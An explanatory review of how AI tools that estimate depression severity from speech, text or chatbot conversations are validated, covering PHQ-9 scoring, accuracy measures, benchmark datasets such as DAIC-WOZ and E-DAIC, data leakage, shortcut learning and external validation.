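# AI Depression Severity Estimators: The Evidence Needed Before Clinical Use

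## What depression severity estimators do and what validation means

A depression severity estimator is software that outputs a depression score or category from a person's speech, text, video or sensor data, without that person filling in a questionnaire. The World Health Organization estimates that about 280 million people have depression. Clinics measure it mostly through questionnaires and interviews, which take effort, and some patients stop completing them. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on a mental health app in which the more depressed participants dropped out sooner, and people who were not improving stopped filling in the questionnaire before people who were. The completed questionnaires therefore make recovery look more common than it is. The main attraction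 of an estimator is that it works from speech or writing that already exists.

Validation means testing whether an estimator's score is good enough for a stated purpose. The purpose has to be chosen first, because a score that is good enough for comparing two groups of patients may still be a poor basis for deciding one patient's care.

### How clinicians measure depression now

General practices screen for depression most often with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9). Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (*The PHQ-9*, 2001) built it from the nine symptoms that define major depression in the DSM, the American diagnostic manual: loss of interest, low mood, poor or excessive sleep, tiredness, changes in appetite, feelings of failure, trouble concentrating, slowness or restlessness, and thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. Patients rate how often each symptom has bothered them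 over the last two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total ranges from 0 to 27.

Five severity bands divide that range. A total below 5 counts as minimal, 5 to 9 as mild, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe, and anything from 20 up as severe. A score of 10 is the usual cutoff for possible major depression. Kroenke and colleagues chose the boundaries partly because 5, 10, 15 and 20 are easy for clinicians to remember, and they found that using other boundaries did not noticeably change how the bands related to patients' daily functioning. A patient whose score rises from 14 to 15 moves into a more severe band, even though their condition may hardly have changed.

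The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without the question on suicidal thoughts. It is scored from 0 to 24 and keeps the cutoff of 10. The trial report *Digitally managing depression* explains that researchers prefer it when they have only remote contact with participants. Omitting the question barely affects how the scale performs as a whole, but it matters more for software, because an estimator trained only on PHQ-8 totals has no label for suicidal thoughts to learn from. Among the chatbot users Tieleman and colleagues studied, 60.6% marked that question above zero.

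Clinicians can also do the rating themselves. With the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HAM-D) or the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), a trained rater talks to the patient and scores each symptom based on what the patient reports and what the rater observes. The HAM-D can take 15 to 30 minutes. The MADRS is about half as long but still needs a specially trained clinician. *ADAPTS* (Vail, Cicconet and colleagues, 2026) notes that US regulators judge antidepressants by scales of this kind, that ordinary clinics seldom use them, and that trained raters still disagree a good deal.

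A diagnosis is different from a severity score. Major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, one of them low mood or loss of interest, and the clinician must also rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania. Suppose two patients both score 12 on the PHQ-9. One marks six symptoms, including low mood, as present more than half the days, which is enough symptoms for the diagnosis. The other marks three symptoms at that level and the remaining six as present on several days, which is not enough. To determine whether such patients meet the diagnosis, researchers use a structured clinical interview, in which a trained assessor asks set questions. The best known is the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID).

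These interviews differ in how much judgement they leave to the assessor. In a conference abstract printed in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, Levis and colleagues liken a semi-structured interview to a guided diagnostic conversation, in which the interviewer can add questions, and describe a fully structured interview as a script that a layperson reads word for word. The type of interview affects how accurate a questionnaire appears to be. In *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021) pooled data on 44,503 people from 100 studies. A PHQ-9 score of 10 or more identified 85% of people diagnosed with major depression in semi-structured interviews. Across possible cutoffs, the share identified was 7% to 24% higher with semi-structured interviews than with fully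 structured ones.

The same test can look better or worse depending on its reference standard, the measurement researchers treat as the right answer. For many estimators, that standard is the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9, questionnaires that people fill in about their own symptoms. An estimator that matched this standard perfectly would predict how a person fills in the questionnaire, including the questionnaire's errors in measuring depression.

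### How software turns words or sound into a score

Nearly all estimators are trained on data that pairs each person's recording or text with a depression score. Training adjusts the model until its outputs come close to those scores. How the trained model processes a new person's data depends on the type of input.

Voice models mostly analyse how a person speaks rather than what they say. Depression affects the brain circuits that control movement, including speech, and depressed people tend to speak more slowly, with less energy, flatter pitch and longer pauses. *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 evaluations of such models. In 21 of them, developers used hand-crafted features: pitch, loudness, jitter and shimmer (tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness), and coefficients that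 summarise the shape of the sound spectrum. A fairly simple classifier then maps those features to a category. Other developers pass the audio through a neural network already trained for a task such as speech recognition and use its internal representation. In ten evaluations, participants only read a text aloud.

Transcript models estimate depression severity from what is said. ADAPTS, built by Vail and colleagues at the company Deliberate Solutions, first removes silence and noise from a recorded clinical interview. It then transcribes the speech, timestamps each word, and separates the two voices, labeling them as clinician and patient. Fifteen language-model agents search the whole transcript, each for evidence on one HAM-D symptom area, such as insomnia or depressed mood. Each agent writes a justification and assigns points. A clinician who doubts the result can check which passages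 led to which points.

Chatbot-based estimators use messages that people did not write for assessment. Tieleman and colleagues, who all work for Slingshot AI, built one using conversations with Ash, the company's AI mental health product. They fed each user's first week of messages, up to 300, into Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available language model. They had replaced the part of the model that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs only an estimated PHQ-9 total, without item scores or reasons. The training data came from 3,111 users who had completed the PHQ-9 and 2,413 who had not, whose scores other models had estimated.

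How an estimator handles symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned can change the severity category. Suppose a woman tells her therapist: "I wake at four most nights and just lie there. I used to climb on Sundays but I can't be bothered now, most days I can't be bothered with anything. And I'm wiped out by lunch, every single day." An estimator that scores each item could give 2 points for sleep, 2 for loss of interest and 3 for tiredness, for a total of 7, which is mild. But she hasn't mentioned the other six symptoms. If the software enters 0 for each of them, the total stays at 7. If it enters 1 for each, because people who talk like this usually have some of the others, the total is 13, which is moderate and above the cutoff. A model that outputs only a total also allows for unmentioned symptoms in some way, but users can't see how.

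### What the score is for

*Screening in primary care* means testing people not already identified as depressed, then properly assessing those who test positive. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends it, but its Canadian and British counterparts do not. An estimator for screening needs a study that checks its accuracy against diagnostic interviews in ordinary patients, few of whom are depressed. In the pooled data of Negeri and colleagues, about 10% had major depression. Among the Ash users, 81.8% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, so results from that group are a weak guide to accuracy in general practice.

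*Tracking a patient between therapy sessions* means measuring whether a known patient has improved since last week. Tieleman and colleagues point out that clinicians generally regard a change of 5 points on the PHQ-9 as meaningful, and that their model is off by about 4 points on average. An error that large is a concern, but its effect on tracking depends on whether it is consistent for each patient. An estimator that scored the same woman 4 points too high every week would still measure her change accurately, while one whose errors varied from week to week would obscure it. Only repeated measurements of the same people can distinguish these cases, and the Ash study compared each user's estimate with a single questionnaire.

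*Alerting a therapist to deterioration* depends most on accuracy at the severe end of the scale and on timing. The tool has to catch people who are getting worse early enough to help them, with few enough false alarms that therapists keep reading the alerts. Tieleman and colleagues consider their own model unready for this. Of 127 test users with severe questionnaire scores, it placed 51 in the severe band. Routine outcome monitoring, in which therapists see repeated symptom measurements during treatment, is a good precedent. Systems of this kind that flag patients who are off track can reduce deterioration and dropout, but they use questionnaires, and a less accurate signal might not bring the same benefit.

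*Steering an AI therapy product* removes the clinician from the loop. The software itself changes strategy, or recommends a higher level of care, when the score suggests that a user is not improving. If a severely depressed user gets a low estimate, the product may continue unchanged, with no one there to notice how unwell she sounds. The next estimate is then based on a conversation the software has altered, so an early mistake could lead to later ones. Ruling this out requires comparing how users fare with the steering switched on and off, because accuracy figures alone cannot do so.

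### The accuracy measures

Most of these measures come out of a table with two rows and two columns. Kroenke and colleagues had mental health professionals interview 580 primary care patients without seeing their PHQ-9 scores, and their published counts give this result at the cutoff of 10:

| | Major depression at interview | No major depression at interview | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 of 10 or more (flagged) | 36 | 67 | 103 |
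| PHQ-9 below 10 (not flagged) | 5 | 472 | 477 |
| Total | 41 | 539 | 580 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags: 36 of 41, or 88%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged: 472 of 539, also 88%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are true cases, and here it is only 36 of 103, or 35%. Nothing went wrong in the study. Non-cases outnumbered cases thirteen to one, so even a small error rate among them produced more false alarms than there were true cases to find. (About half of the 67 did have a lesser depressive disorder, so calling them false alarms is a little harsh.)

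PPV is easy to misread because it rises with how common the condition is in the group tested. The Ash model reached a PPV of 91% for a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, with a specificity of only 64%. But 80% of the test users had scores that high, so flagging every user would have given a PPV of 80%.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) covers all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The PHQ-9 reached 0.95 against the interviews in the 2001 study, and the Ash model reached 0.88 against the PHQ-9 cutoff. The difference between these two values means little because one study used interviews as the reference standard and the other used a questionnaire.

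The usual measure for tools that output a score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance in scale points between the estimated and the recorded score. The Ash model's MAE was 3.98, nearly the width of a severity band. Its error varied with severity because its estimates cluster towards the middle of the scale. The error was 3.13 points for users with mild scores, 5.04 for those with severe scores and 6.43 for those with minimal scores. The model placed only one of the 29 test users with minimal symptoms in the minimal band.

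Calibration is the agreement between a tool's scores and what researchers observe in the people scored. The Ash model placed 84 test users in the severe band; 51 of them had severe questionnaire scores, 24 moderately severe and 9 moderate. A tool can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. If it added exactly 5 points to everyone's true score, its AUC would be perfect, but it would push every mildly depressed person over the cutoff. Vail and colleagues make the same point about correlation, and add that developers may be able to correct a constant offset, whereas large scattered errors are more worrying.

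Some tools can also return an indeterminate result instead of classifying the person. The two-by-two table has no cell for these people. If researchers leave them out, the accuracy figures cover only the people the tool classified.

### The order of evidence

A tool can go through five kinds of study before clinical use, each testing something the previous one did not settle.

| Step | What researchers do | Question it answers |
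|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Train on part of an existing collection and test on the rest | Do the recordings or texts contain a usable signal? |
| New populations (external validation) | Run the finished, unchanged model on people from a different source | Does the signal hold up elsewhere? |
| Prospective accuracy study | Fix the tool and its threshold, then recruit new people and compare the output with a reference standard | How often is it right in the people it is meant for? |
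| Impact trial | Compare patients, usually at random, with and without the tool's output | Are patients better off when someone acts on the score? |
| Monitoring after release | Follow accuracy and harms in everyday use | Does it stay accurate and safe? |

Even the first step, separating training data from test data, is easy to get wrong. If a researcher cuts each recording into segments and assigns them at random, the same speaker appears in both sets, and the model can score well by recognising voices. This is called data leakage because information about the test cases reaches the model during training. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues excluded 32 evaluations from their review because of it.

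Readers can confuse prospective data collection with prospective testing of a model. Researchers often collect new recordings according to a careful plan and then develop the model on them. They can fairly call the data prospective, but the model has not been tested on people recruited after it was finished.

Psychiatry has struggled most to show that accurate measurement benefits patients. Digital phenotyping, for example, continuously measures behaviour and mood through phones and wearables. Ortiz and Mulsant (2024) note in *Beyond Step Count* that recent clinical trials had not shown better patient outcomes when clinicians used it. They recommend the route that cardiology took with its risk scores: find the markers, confirm them in large cohorts, then run randomised trials alongside observation in ordinary practice. They expect this to take another decade.

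Most published work on estimating depression has reached only the first step of validation. Of the 37 voice evaluations that Muntean-Codrea and colleagues assessed, 25 tested the model only on held-out portions of the dataset used to train it. Twelve included external validation, and three took place in a working clinical or community setting. The median sample was 118 people. The review is inconsistent about prospective testing. Its methods section says that no evaluation ran a pre-specified model on newly arriving patients, but its results section describes three that came very close to doing so. The review also excluded severity scoring and datasets labelled only by self-report, so its figures describe systems closely related to many severity estimators, not those estimators themselves.

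Research on text looks no further along. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, 2026) reviewed 201 studies published from 2019 to 2024, about three quarters of them on depression. It found no rigorous validation in a realistic clinical setting and no system known to be in routine care. A smaller review, *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, covers ten studies of language-based depression screening. Six of the ten use data from the same 275 people, whose recorded interviews make up the DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC datasets.

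## Accuracy studies on benchmark recordings

A benchmark is a shared dataset that research groups use to test their models and compare results. The usual benchmarks for depression severity are DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, two releases of the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus. Much of the published evidence that software can estimate depression comes from these recordings.

### The interviews in DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC

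DAIC-WOZ contains audio, video and transcripts of 189 interviews in which participants talked to an animated interviewer on a screen. A hidden person operated the interviewer, hence "WOZ", for "Wizard of Oz". The participants were US military veterans and members of the public in the Los Angeles area, not patients in therapy. In 2019, E-DAIC enlarged the collection to 275 people. All of them filled in the PHQ-8, and their total score is the label, so neither dataset tests a model against a clinician's diagnosis.

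Most researchers who use E-DAIC follow its official split of 163 people for training, 56 for development (choosing between versions of a model) and 56 for the final test. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) reports that 86 of the 275 people score as depressed. If the proportion is the same in the test group, about 17 people there score as depressed, and correctly identifying one more of them raises a model's sensitivity by about 6 percentage points.

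The field depends heavily on these few people. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 123 publications on detecting depression from what people say or write. Of the 129 results in the preprint, 73 came from DAIC or datasets derived from it. Ishikawa and Duke report 73 of 131 for the version published in 2026. By either count, more than half of the results rest largely on one collection of single interviews in English.

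### Pooled accuracy across studies

Fisher and colleagues kept one result per dataset so that the DAIC recordings would not dominate the average. Across 43 studies, models correctly classified 80% of people as depressed or not depressed. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was only 71% in the 16 studies where the reviewers could calculate it.

These figures come from different sets of studies, but the lower one is generally preferable because plain accuracy overstates how well a model detects depression when most people are not depressed. One study in the review used emails that cancer patients had sent to their care teams, and only 127 of the 4,070 patients had a recorded depression diagnosis. The model classified 92.5% of its test patients correctly but found only 13% of those with depression. Labelling everyone as not depressed would have been correct about 97%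 of the time.

The pooled figures are probably also optimistic because, when a paper compared several models, the reviewers recorded the one that did best. They rated each study's risk of bias by checking whether it had at least 100 participants, groups of reasonably similar size and a validated measure of depression. The review included only studies that tested on separate data, so that criterion could not be used to distinguish between them. The risk-of-bias rating did not significantly predict accuracy, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a study can meet all these criteria and still use a test set on which dozens of other groups have already tried to get the best score.

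The kind of text made more difference. Accuracy was 84% for structured clinical interviews and 70% for conversations between patients and therapists. The 70% figure comes from only two studies and has a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 84%. Fisher and colleagues suggest that direct questions about mood draw out clearer signs of depression. If so, accuracy on interviews will overstate the same software's accuracy on ordinary therapy sessions.

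### The best current scores

Wu, Li and He (2026) report in *EmoTrack* that their model had a mean absolute error of 2.47 points on DAIC-WOZ. The best of the seven other model versions they tested had an error of 2.82. Nearly all the earlier text models that Fisher and colleagues list for DAIC had errors between 3.2 and 5.7, so reported errors have fallen.

EmoTrack uses a general-purpose large language model to read a transcript and score the participant on 23 features, including signs of each PHQ-8 symptom and distorted patterns of thinking. A second model converts each of the participant's turns into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A trained network then uses the scores and these numbers to estimate the eight symptom scores and adds them up. On the real interviews in DAIC-WOZ, most of the accuracy came from the 23 feature scores. When Wu and colleagues removed them, the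 error nearly doubled, while removing the other input had only a modest effect.

Other published scores are harder to believe. The review lists two models that sorted DAIC-WOZ participants into five severity levels, one with 97% accuracy and the other with 43%. Model design is unlikely to account for a gap that wide, but differences in how each group divided and prepared its data could.

### Models that read the interviewer's questions

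DAIC-WOZ transcripts include both sides of the conversation, and some developers trained their models on both. In 2024 Burdisso and colleagues questioned whether this was valid. Ishikawa and Duke explain that a model can learn which questions the interviewer asked, in what order, and where the questions about past mental health problems come. It can then use these patterns to predict the label without learning anything about how depressed people talk.

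If a participant mentions an old diagnosis of depression, the interviewer might ask when it was and whether treatment helped. Those follow-up questions alone are a strong hint that the participant may be depressed. A model that relies on them could do well on DAIC-WOZ but fail with any therapist who asks different questions.

Developers can avoid this by leaving the interviewer out. Wu and colleagues compared different combinations of speakers and got the lowest error from the participant's words alone. E-DAIC's transcripts include only the participant's side.

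Ishikawa and Duke made their own transcripts of both sides of the interviews to give a language model the context for each answer. They argue that the shortcut cannot arise in their design, because nobody trained the model on the E-DAIC labels and it passes on only a single probability. This rules out learning the interviewer's habits from the labels, but a capable language model might still infer from a follow-up question that the participant has a history of depression.

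### The same speaker in training and test data

Danylenko and Unold (2026) checked how often studies of DAIC-WOZ suffer from data leakage, with recordings of one person in both the training and the test data. Ishikawa and Duke report their counts: of 66 studies, at least six had let the same participants into both sets, and another sixteen described their methods too vaguely for anyone to tell. A third of the studies therefore either had the fault or could not rule it out. Danylenko and Unold also ran an experiment in which leakage substantially inflated performance on the validation data. Yeh and colleagues (2026) carried out a controlled study of the same problem in speech models, under the apt title *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*

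Ishikawa and Duke then measured accuracy on E-DAIC with this fault removed. They trained a model on 274 participants, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until every participant had been tested once. They compared a text model trained on the transcripts, the probability of depression given by an openly available language model not trained on E-DAIC, and a combination of the two.

| Model | Depressed people flagged (of 86) | Others wrongly flagged (of 189) | Macro-F1 | AUC |
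|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained text model | 43 | 48 | 0.621 | 0.647 |
| Untrained language model | 58 | 51 | 0.686 | 0.825 |
| Both combined | 54 | 34 | 0.723 | 0.768 |

F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in one number. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for depressed people and the F1 for everyone else, so a model can't score well if it performs poorly on the smaller group. As far as Ishikawa and Duke know, the combined model's macro-F1 of 0.723 is the highest reported with this method of testing, but it is lower than many scores from the official split.

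The combined model missed 32 of the 86 depressed participants, and 34 of the 88 people it flagged were not depressed according to their questionnaire. It also had a lower AUC than the language model alone, meaning it was worse at ranking people. Which model is better depends on whether the user needs a yes-or-no answer or a ranking from least to most depressed.

The language model's probabilities also needed adjusting. The best cutoff was about 0.15, so someone with an estimated 20% chance of depression counted as a case. A therapist who saw "20%" on a screen would probably conclude that the person wasn't depressed.

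### Rankings on a 56-person test set

Papers on depression detection often claim to beat earlier models by a few points on the official E-DAIC test set. Ishikawa and Duke tested whether the 56 people in that set are enough to support such claims. They built 96 model configurations from eight combinations of audio, video, text and language-model scores, two ways of summarising an interview and six learning algorithms.

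They ranked all 96 twice, once using cross-validation on the 219 people outside the test set and once using the official test set. For cross-validation, they split the 219 people into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been tested on once.

The configurations' rankings in cross-validation and on the official test agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The best configuration in cross-validation came 20th on the official test, and the best on the official test came 41st in cross-validation. No configuration was in the top three of both rankings, and about a quarter of all pairs of configurations were in the opposite order in the two rankings.

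To see how much the winner's result depended on luck, the researchers drew 4,000 new test groups at random from the same 56 people, allowing the same person to be picked more than once. The winner came first in 32.3% of the groups, and its rank ranged from 1st to 19th in the middle 95% of draws.

Ishikawa and Duke do not attribute all of this to chance, because the people in the official test set also differ somewhat from those in the training set. They also do not call the split worthless. A correlation of 0.70 is enough to separate good models from bad ones, but not to tell which of two good models is better. When a group tries many versions and publishes the one that scores best, that score will usually be partly due to luck.

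The same caution applies to EmoTrack's lead on DAIC-WOZ, where the test set has only 47 people. Its average error was 0.35 points lower than the runner-up's, but EmoTrack's error had a standard deviation of 0.39 across five training runs. That figure doesn't include the variation from testing on a different 47 people. A low error on one small group is also weak evidence of accuracy on other groups, and two published models with near-perfect scores did much worse when Ishikawa and Duke ran them on different datasets.

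### Text models and explicit symptom talk

Text models usually beat audio and video models on these benchmarks, possibly because they pick up subtle habits of language that depressed people share. A simpler explanation is that participants tell the interviewer they are sleeping badly and feel hopeless.

Ishikawa and Duke tested this by comparing different parts of each participant's interview. They had a language model rate stretches of the interview from 0 to 3 for how much the participant talked about their own depressive symptoms. They then ran their depression models separately on the parts with a lot of symptom talk and the parts with little. Because both parts came from the same interview, the participant's actual depression was the same in each.

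The text model's estimated probability of depression was 0.422 higher, on average, for the symptom-dense parts, while the audio model's estimate was almost unchanged (−0.004). This difference between text and audio appeared in all five repetitions with different random starting points. The researchers acknowledge that its exact size depends on how the language model sorted the passages. The audio model's steady score may not be a strength, since a model that had learned little about depression would also score both parts similarly.

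The researchers do not regard the text result as a flaw in itself because, they write, direct discussion of mood, sleep, appetite or suicidal thoughts is meaningful in a clinical interview, and clinicians rely on it too. They object to the stronger claim that such a model has found hidden markers of depression that work whatever the person is talking about.

This distinction matters for therapy because an interviewer can make sure that symptoms come up, but a patient in therapy may spend the hour on an argument with her brother. If she talked about her sleep and appetite the week before, a text model could score her as much improved even though she is just as depressed. Therapists would most want a second source of information about the patients who avoid talking about their symptoms.

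### Correct predictions without evidence

A model can also give the right answer about a symptom that the conversation never covered. If most people in a dataset have no sleep problem, "no sleep problem" will usually be correct even when nobody mentioned sleep. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *EVIDIAL*.

One study used language models to judge whether interview transcripts from 343 people contained enough evidence to decide if each of eight symptoms was present. The interviews came from E-DAIC and from PDCH, a Chinese collection of psychiatric consultations. A remark about a mother's insomnia did not count as evidence, nor did one about the speaker's own insomnia years ago in college. Of the 2,744 cases, one for each person and symptom, 82.8% had missing or incomplete evidence. The evidence was sufficient in 74.1% of the PDCH cases but only 1.9% of the E-DAIC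 cases.

Xu and colleagues then asked three small commercial language models to judge 87 of these cases, using four prompt styles. Between 69.2% and 96.9% of the predictions that matched the recorded label lacked sufficient evidence in the transcript. Requiring the models to quote the patient did not solve the problem. When allowed to decline cases with weak evidence, the models gave fewer unsupported answers, but they answered only 34.5% to 67.8% of the cases. At least 69% of the answers that matched the label in this setting still lacked sufficient evidence.

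The researchers' definition of evidence raises these percentages. To show that a symptom is absent, a transcript has to rule out every part of it. The statistical model that combined the automated judges' verdicts classified no cases as meeting this standard, although taking the most common verdict would have given six. Every correct "no symptom" answer therefore counted as unsupported. But 76.0% of the cases with a positive label also lacked sufficient evidence.

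The language models used as judges did poorly when the researchers altered passages in ways that should have changed the verdict. Individual models got only 4% to 28% of the altered cases right, while human annotators got 80% to 92%. But when people labelled 120 of the original cases, the average share of correct answers that lacked support barely changed, from 81.8% to 79.1%. The very low figure for E-DAIC needs more caution because a language model had reformatted those transcripts and nobody had independently checked that it preserved their meaning.

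The questionnaire scores can still be correct, since participants knew things about themselves that they did not tell the interviewer. But these gaps in the interviews affect how far a clinician can trust a symptom-by-symptom breakdown. A sleep score of 0 might mean that the patient said she was sleeping well, or that nobody asked. If the tool shows the passage supporting the score, or shows that there is none, the clinician can tell which.

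### Ratings of clinical-trial and research interviews

In drug trials for depression, a trained rater asks about every symptom, so the interviews should contain the evidence missing from E-DAIC. *The MADRS Pipeline* (Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for these interviews by researchers at the clinical-trials company Clario. They had 1,602 recordings of about 40 minutes each. The raters had followed a standard script for the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, which scores ten symptoms from 0 to 6.

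The software transcribes the recording, and a language model sorts the transcript into ten parts, one for each symptom. A smaller model, trained on 1,100 of the interviews, then scores each part. On 251 test interviews with patients not in the training data, its total scores had a correlation of 0.867 with expert reviewers' scores and a mean absolute error of 2.96 points on a 60-point scale, or about 5% of the range. EmoTrack's error on DAIC-WOZ is about 10% of the PHQ-8's range.

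This task is easier because the script ensures that the patient talks about each symptom, and because the reviewers scored the same recordings that the software processed. A PHQ-8 total, by contrast, reflects whatever the participant was thinking about while filling in the form. The result is good evidence that software can score a complete symptom interview, which therapists rarely conduct.

Fodor and colleagues also tested whether the software could help find interviews that the original rater had scored badly. Reviewers had marked 60 of 610 interviews as faulty, and the researchers trained a classifier to spot them from the differences between the rater's scores and a reference set of scores. With the reviewers' scores as the reference, the classifier worked well, with a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.704, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The coefficient fell to 0.123 when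 the software's scores were the reference, and in an average test round this version caught about 8 of 30 faulty interviews and wrongly flagged about 36 of 275 sound ones.

A system's scores can correlate closely with experts' ratings across a group of patients and still be too imprecise to show which individual ratings are wrong. A therapist faces a similar problem when deciding whether one patient's score is out of line.

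Vail and colleagues tested ADAPTS, the system with a separate agent for each symptom, on more varied interviews. The participants were 121 people from outpatient eating disorder services, most of them with mild depressive symptoms, and 83 people from a depression research study. In one group, the interviewers merged three rating scales into a single conversation, and in the other, they went through two scales in turn. Across five language models, correlations with human depression ratings ranged from 0.80 to 0.85, and average errors ranged from 3.2 to 4.4 points.

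Agreement on individual symptoms was uneven. Correlations were 0.70 or higher for depressed mood but only between 0.20 and 0.37 for psychological anxiety. The researchers left out slowed movement and agitation because a rater can't see them in a transcript. Both can be prominent in severe depression.

They also gave the agents written rules that expert raters use, such as not counting insomnia with an obvious outside cause. This raised one model's correlation from 0.800 to 0.877, but its average error went up too, from 3.37 to 3.69 points. (The paper's abstract gives 0.877 as a measure of absolute agreement. In the results for both groups together, the highest value of that measure for depression is 0.844.)

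Human ratings are an imperfect reference standard. Vail and colleagues asked a senior rater to rescore the interviews on which the first ratings had differed most, without seeing the earlier ratings. Compared with the senior rater's scores, the software's total error was 22 points and the original raters' was 26. This four-point difference, summed over a few deliberately chosen interviews, is too small to show that the software is better, but it does suggest that the human raters made some of the apparent errors.

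### Simulated counselling over several sessions

DAIC participants gave one interview each, so their data cannot show whether a tool can follow a patient over time. Recordings of real therapy with a depression score for every session are scarce, and privacy makes them hard to share. Li, He and Wu (2026) therefore simulated the clients in *LONGCOUNSEL-8*, which contains 7,749 five-session courses of counselling. It extends CounselArc, a dataset the same researchers introduced with EmoTrack.

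Each simulated client combines the background of a real counselling case, five depression totals from a study that measured people every three months, and individual symptom scores from a real survey respondent's answers. The researchers turn these scores into private cues about the client's life, without numbers or questionnaire wording. One language model then plays the client and another the counsellor for 20 exchanges. Since the researchers set the scores before the conversation starts, they know exactly how much the client has changed.

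One study tested five existing methods in nine versions. On the main dataset, the best version had an error of 2.59 points for a single session. Every version was worse at estimating the change from one session to the next than assuming no change, which had an average error of 2.48 points, compared with 2.71 for the best version.

This bears on whether a tool's errors cancel out when it scores the same person repeatedly, a question the Ash study left open. The version with the lowest single-session error was off by 3.06 points when measuring change between sessions. The figure would have been roughly 3.7 if its errors had been completely unrelated from session to session, so some of the error cancelled out, but most did not.

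Assuming no change is useless for spotting a patient who is getting worse, and the models were more useful for this. When scores changed by at least five points, the versions that read only the current session got the direction right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 56% for the best method that ignored the conversation. The models were much worse at detecting when a client crossed the cutoff of 10. No version detected more than 33% of these crossings on the main dataset, or more than 40% on another.

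Giving a model the earlier sessions to read reduced the average error on change, mostly because the estimates moved less. When clients improved by about seven points, one method's average estimate fell by 2.3 points without the earlier sessions and by only 0.4 points with them. Li and colleagues suggest that symptoms the client described in earlier sessions keep the estimate high after the client has recovered. A therapist using such a tool could conclude that an effective treatment was failing.

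Developers can also adjust what kind of mistake a model makes. Wu and colleagues added a penalty in training for scoring a depressed client below the cutoff. On one simulated dataset, this cut the rate of missed cases by 40.4% but raised the average error, the usual benchmark measure, by 5.0%.

Simulated clients are useful for comparing methods under controlled conditions and for finding failures like these, but they are much weaker evidence that a method will work with patients. The simulated clients' own PHQ-8 answers came within 0.3 to 0.5 points of the scores the researchers had set, but the same software produced both the conversation and the answers from the same cues. Real people forget, play things down or leave out what embarrasses them, so their words may match their questionnaires less closely. A language model correctly distinguished excerpts of the two main simulated datasets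 from real counselling 69% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The timing also differs from therapy, since the scores follow measurements taken three months apart, while many therapists see their patients every week. Weekly changes are probably smaller, so a tool with an error of 2.6 points would have even more trouble detecting them. The researchers also set all five scores in advance, so nothing the simulated counsellor says can make the client better or worse.

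## Tests on new populations, languages and questionnaires

In benchmark studies, the same research team recruits, records and questions both the training and test participants in the same way. A clinic's patients will differ in all three respects. External validation tests the model on people from a different source, which can show whether it learned something about depression or only about one set of recordings.

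The test only works if the researchers don't change the model, the threshold that turns its score into a yes or a no, or the processing that turns a recording into the model's input. If they retrain the model on the new group, they are testing a different model. If they choose the threshold after seeing the new group's results, they get the best threshold for those people, which no clinic could know in advance. New transcription or noise-removal software can change the numbers the model receives even when the speech is the same. A clinic can still adapt a tool to its own patients, but it then needs to test the adapted version on a separate group of patients.

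Researchers use the term "external validation" loosely. The review *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* lists four of its ten models as externally validated, but it counts any test on data other than the training data as external validation. For two of those four, all the recordings came from DAIC-WOZ or E-DAIC, which belong to the same collection.

### Pooled datasets

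Some researchers combine several datasets and hold back a share of the people for testing. A model can do well on such a test without recognising depression, even though the test looks more demanding than one that uses a single dataset. *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling, 2026) shows how this can happen, using pooled recordings of 590 speakers from five datasets in English, Mandarin and Italian. The share of depressed people ranged from 11% in one Mandarin dataset to 52% in the Italian one. A simple classifier could tell which dataset a recording came from at least 97.5% of the time. A depression model can therefore learn to recognise the dataset and give higher scores to everyone from a dataset with many depressed people.

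Polak and colleagues calculated the AUC a model could get from this shortcut alone by giving each person a score equal to the share of depressed people in that person's dataset. Suppose there are two datasets of 100 people, with 50 depressed people in the first and 10 in the second. There are 60 × 140 = 8,400 possible pairs of one depressed and one non-depressed person. In 4,500 pairs, the depressed person comes from the first dataset and the other person from the second, so the scores rank them correctly. In another 3,400 pairs, both people come from the same dataset and tie, which counts as half right. The AUC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400, or 0.74, even though the scores use no information from the recordings. For the five real datasets, the AUC was 0.697.

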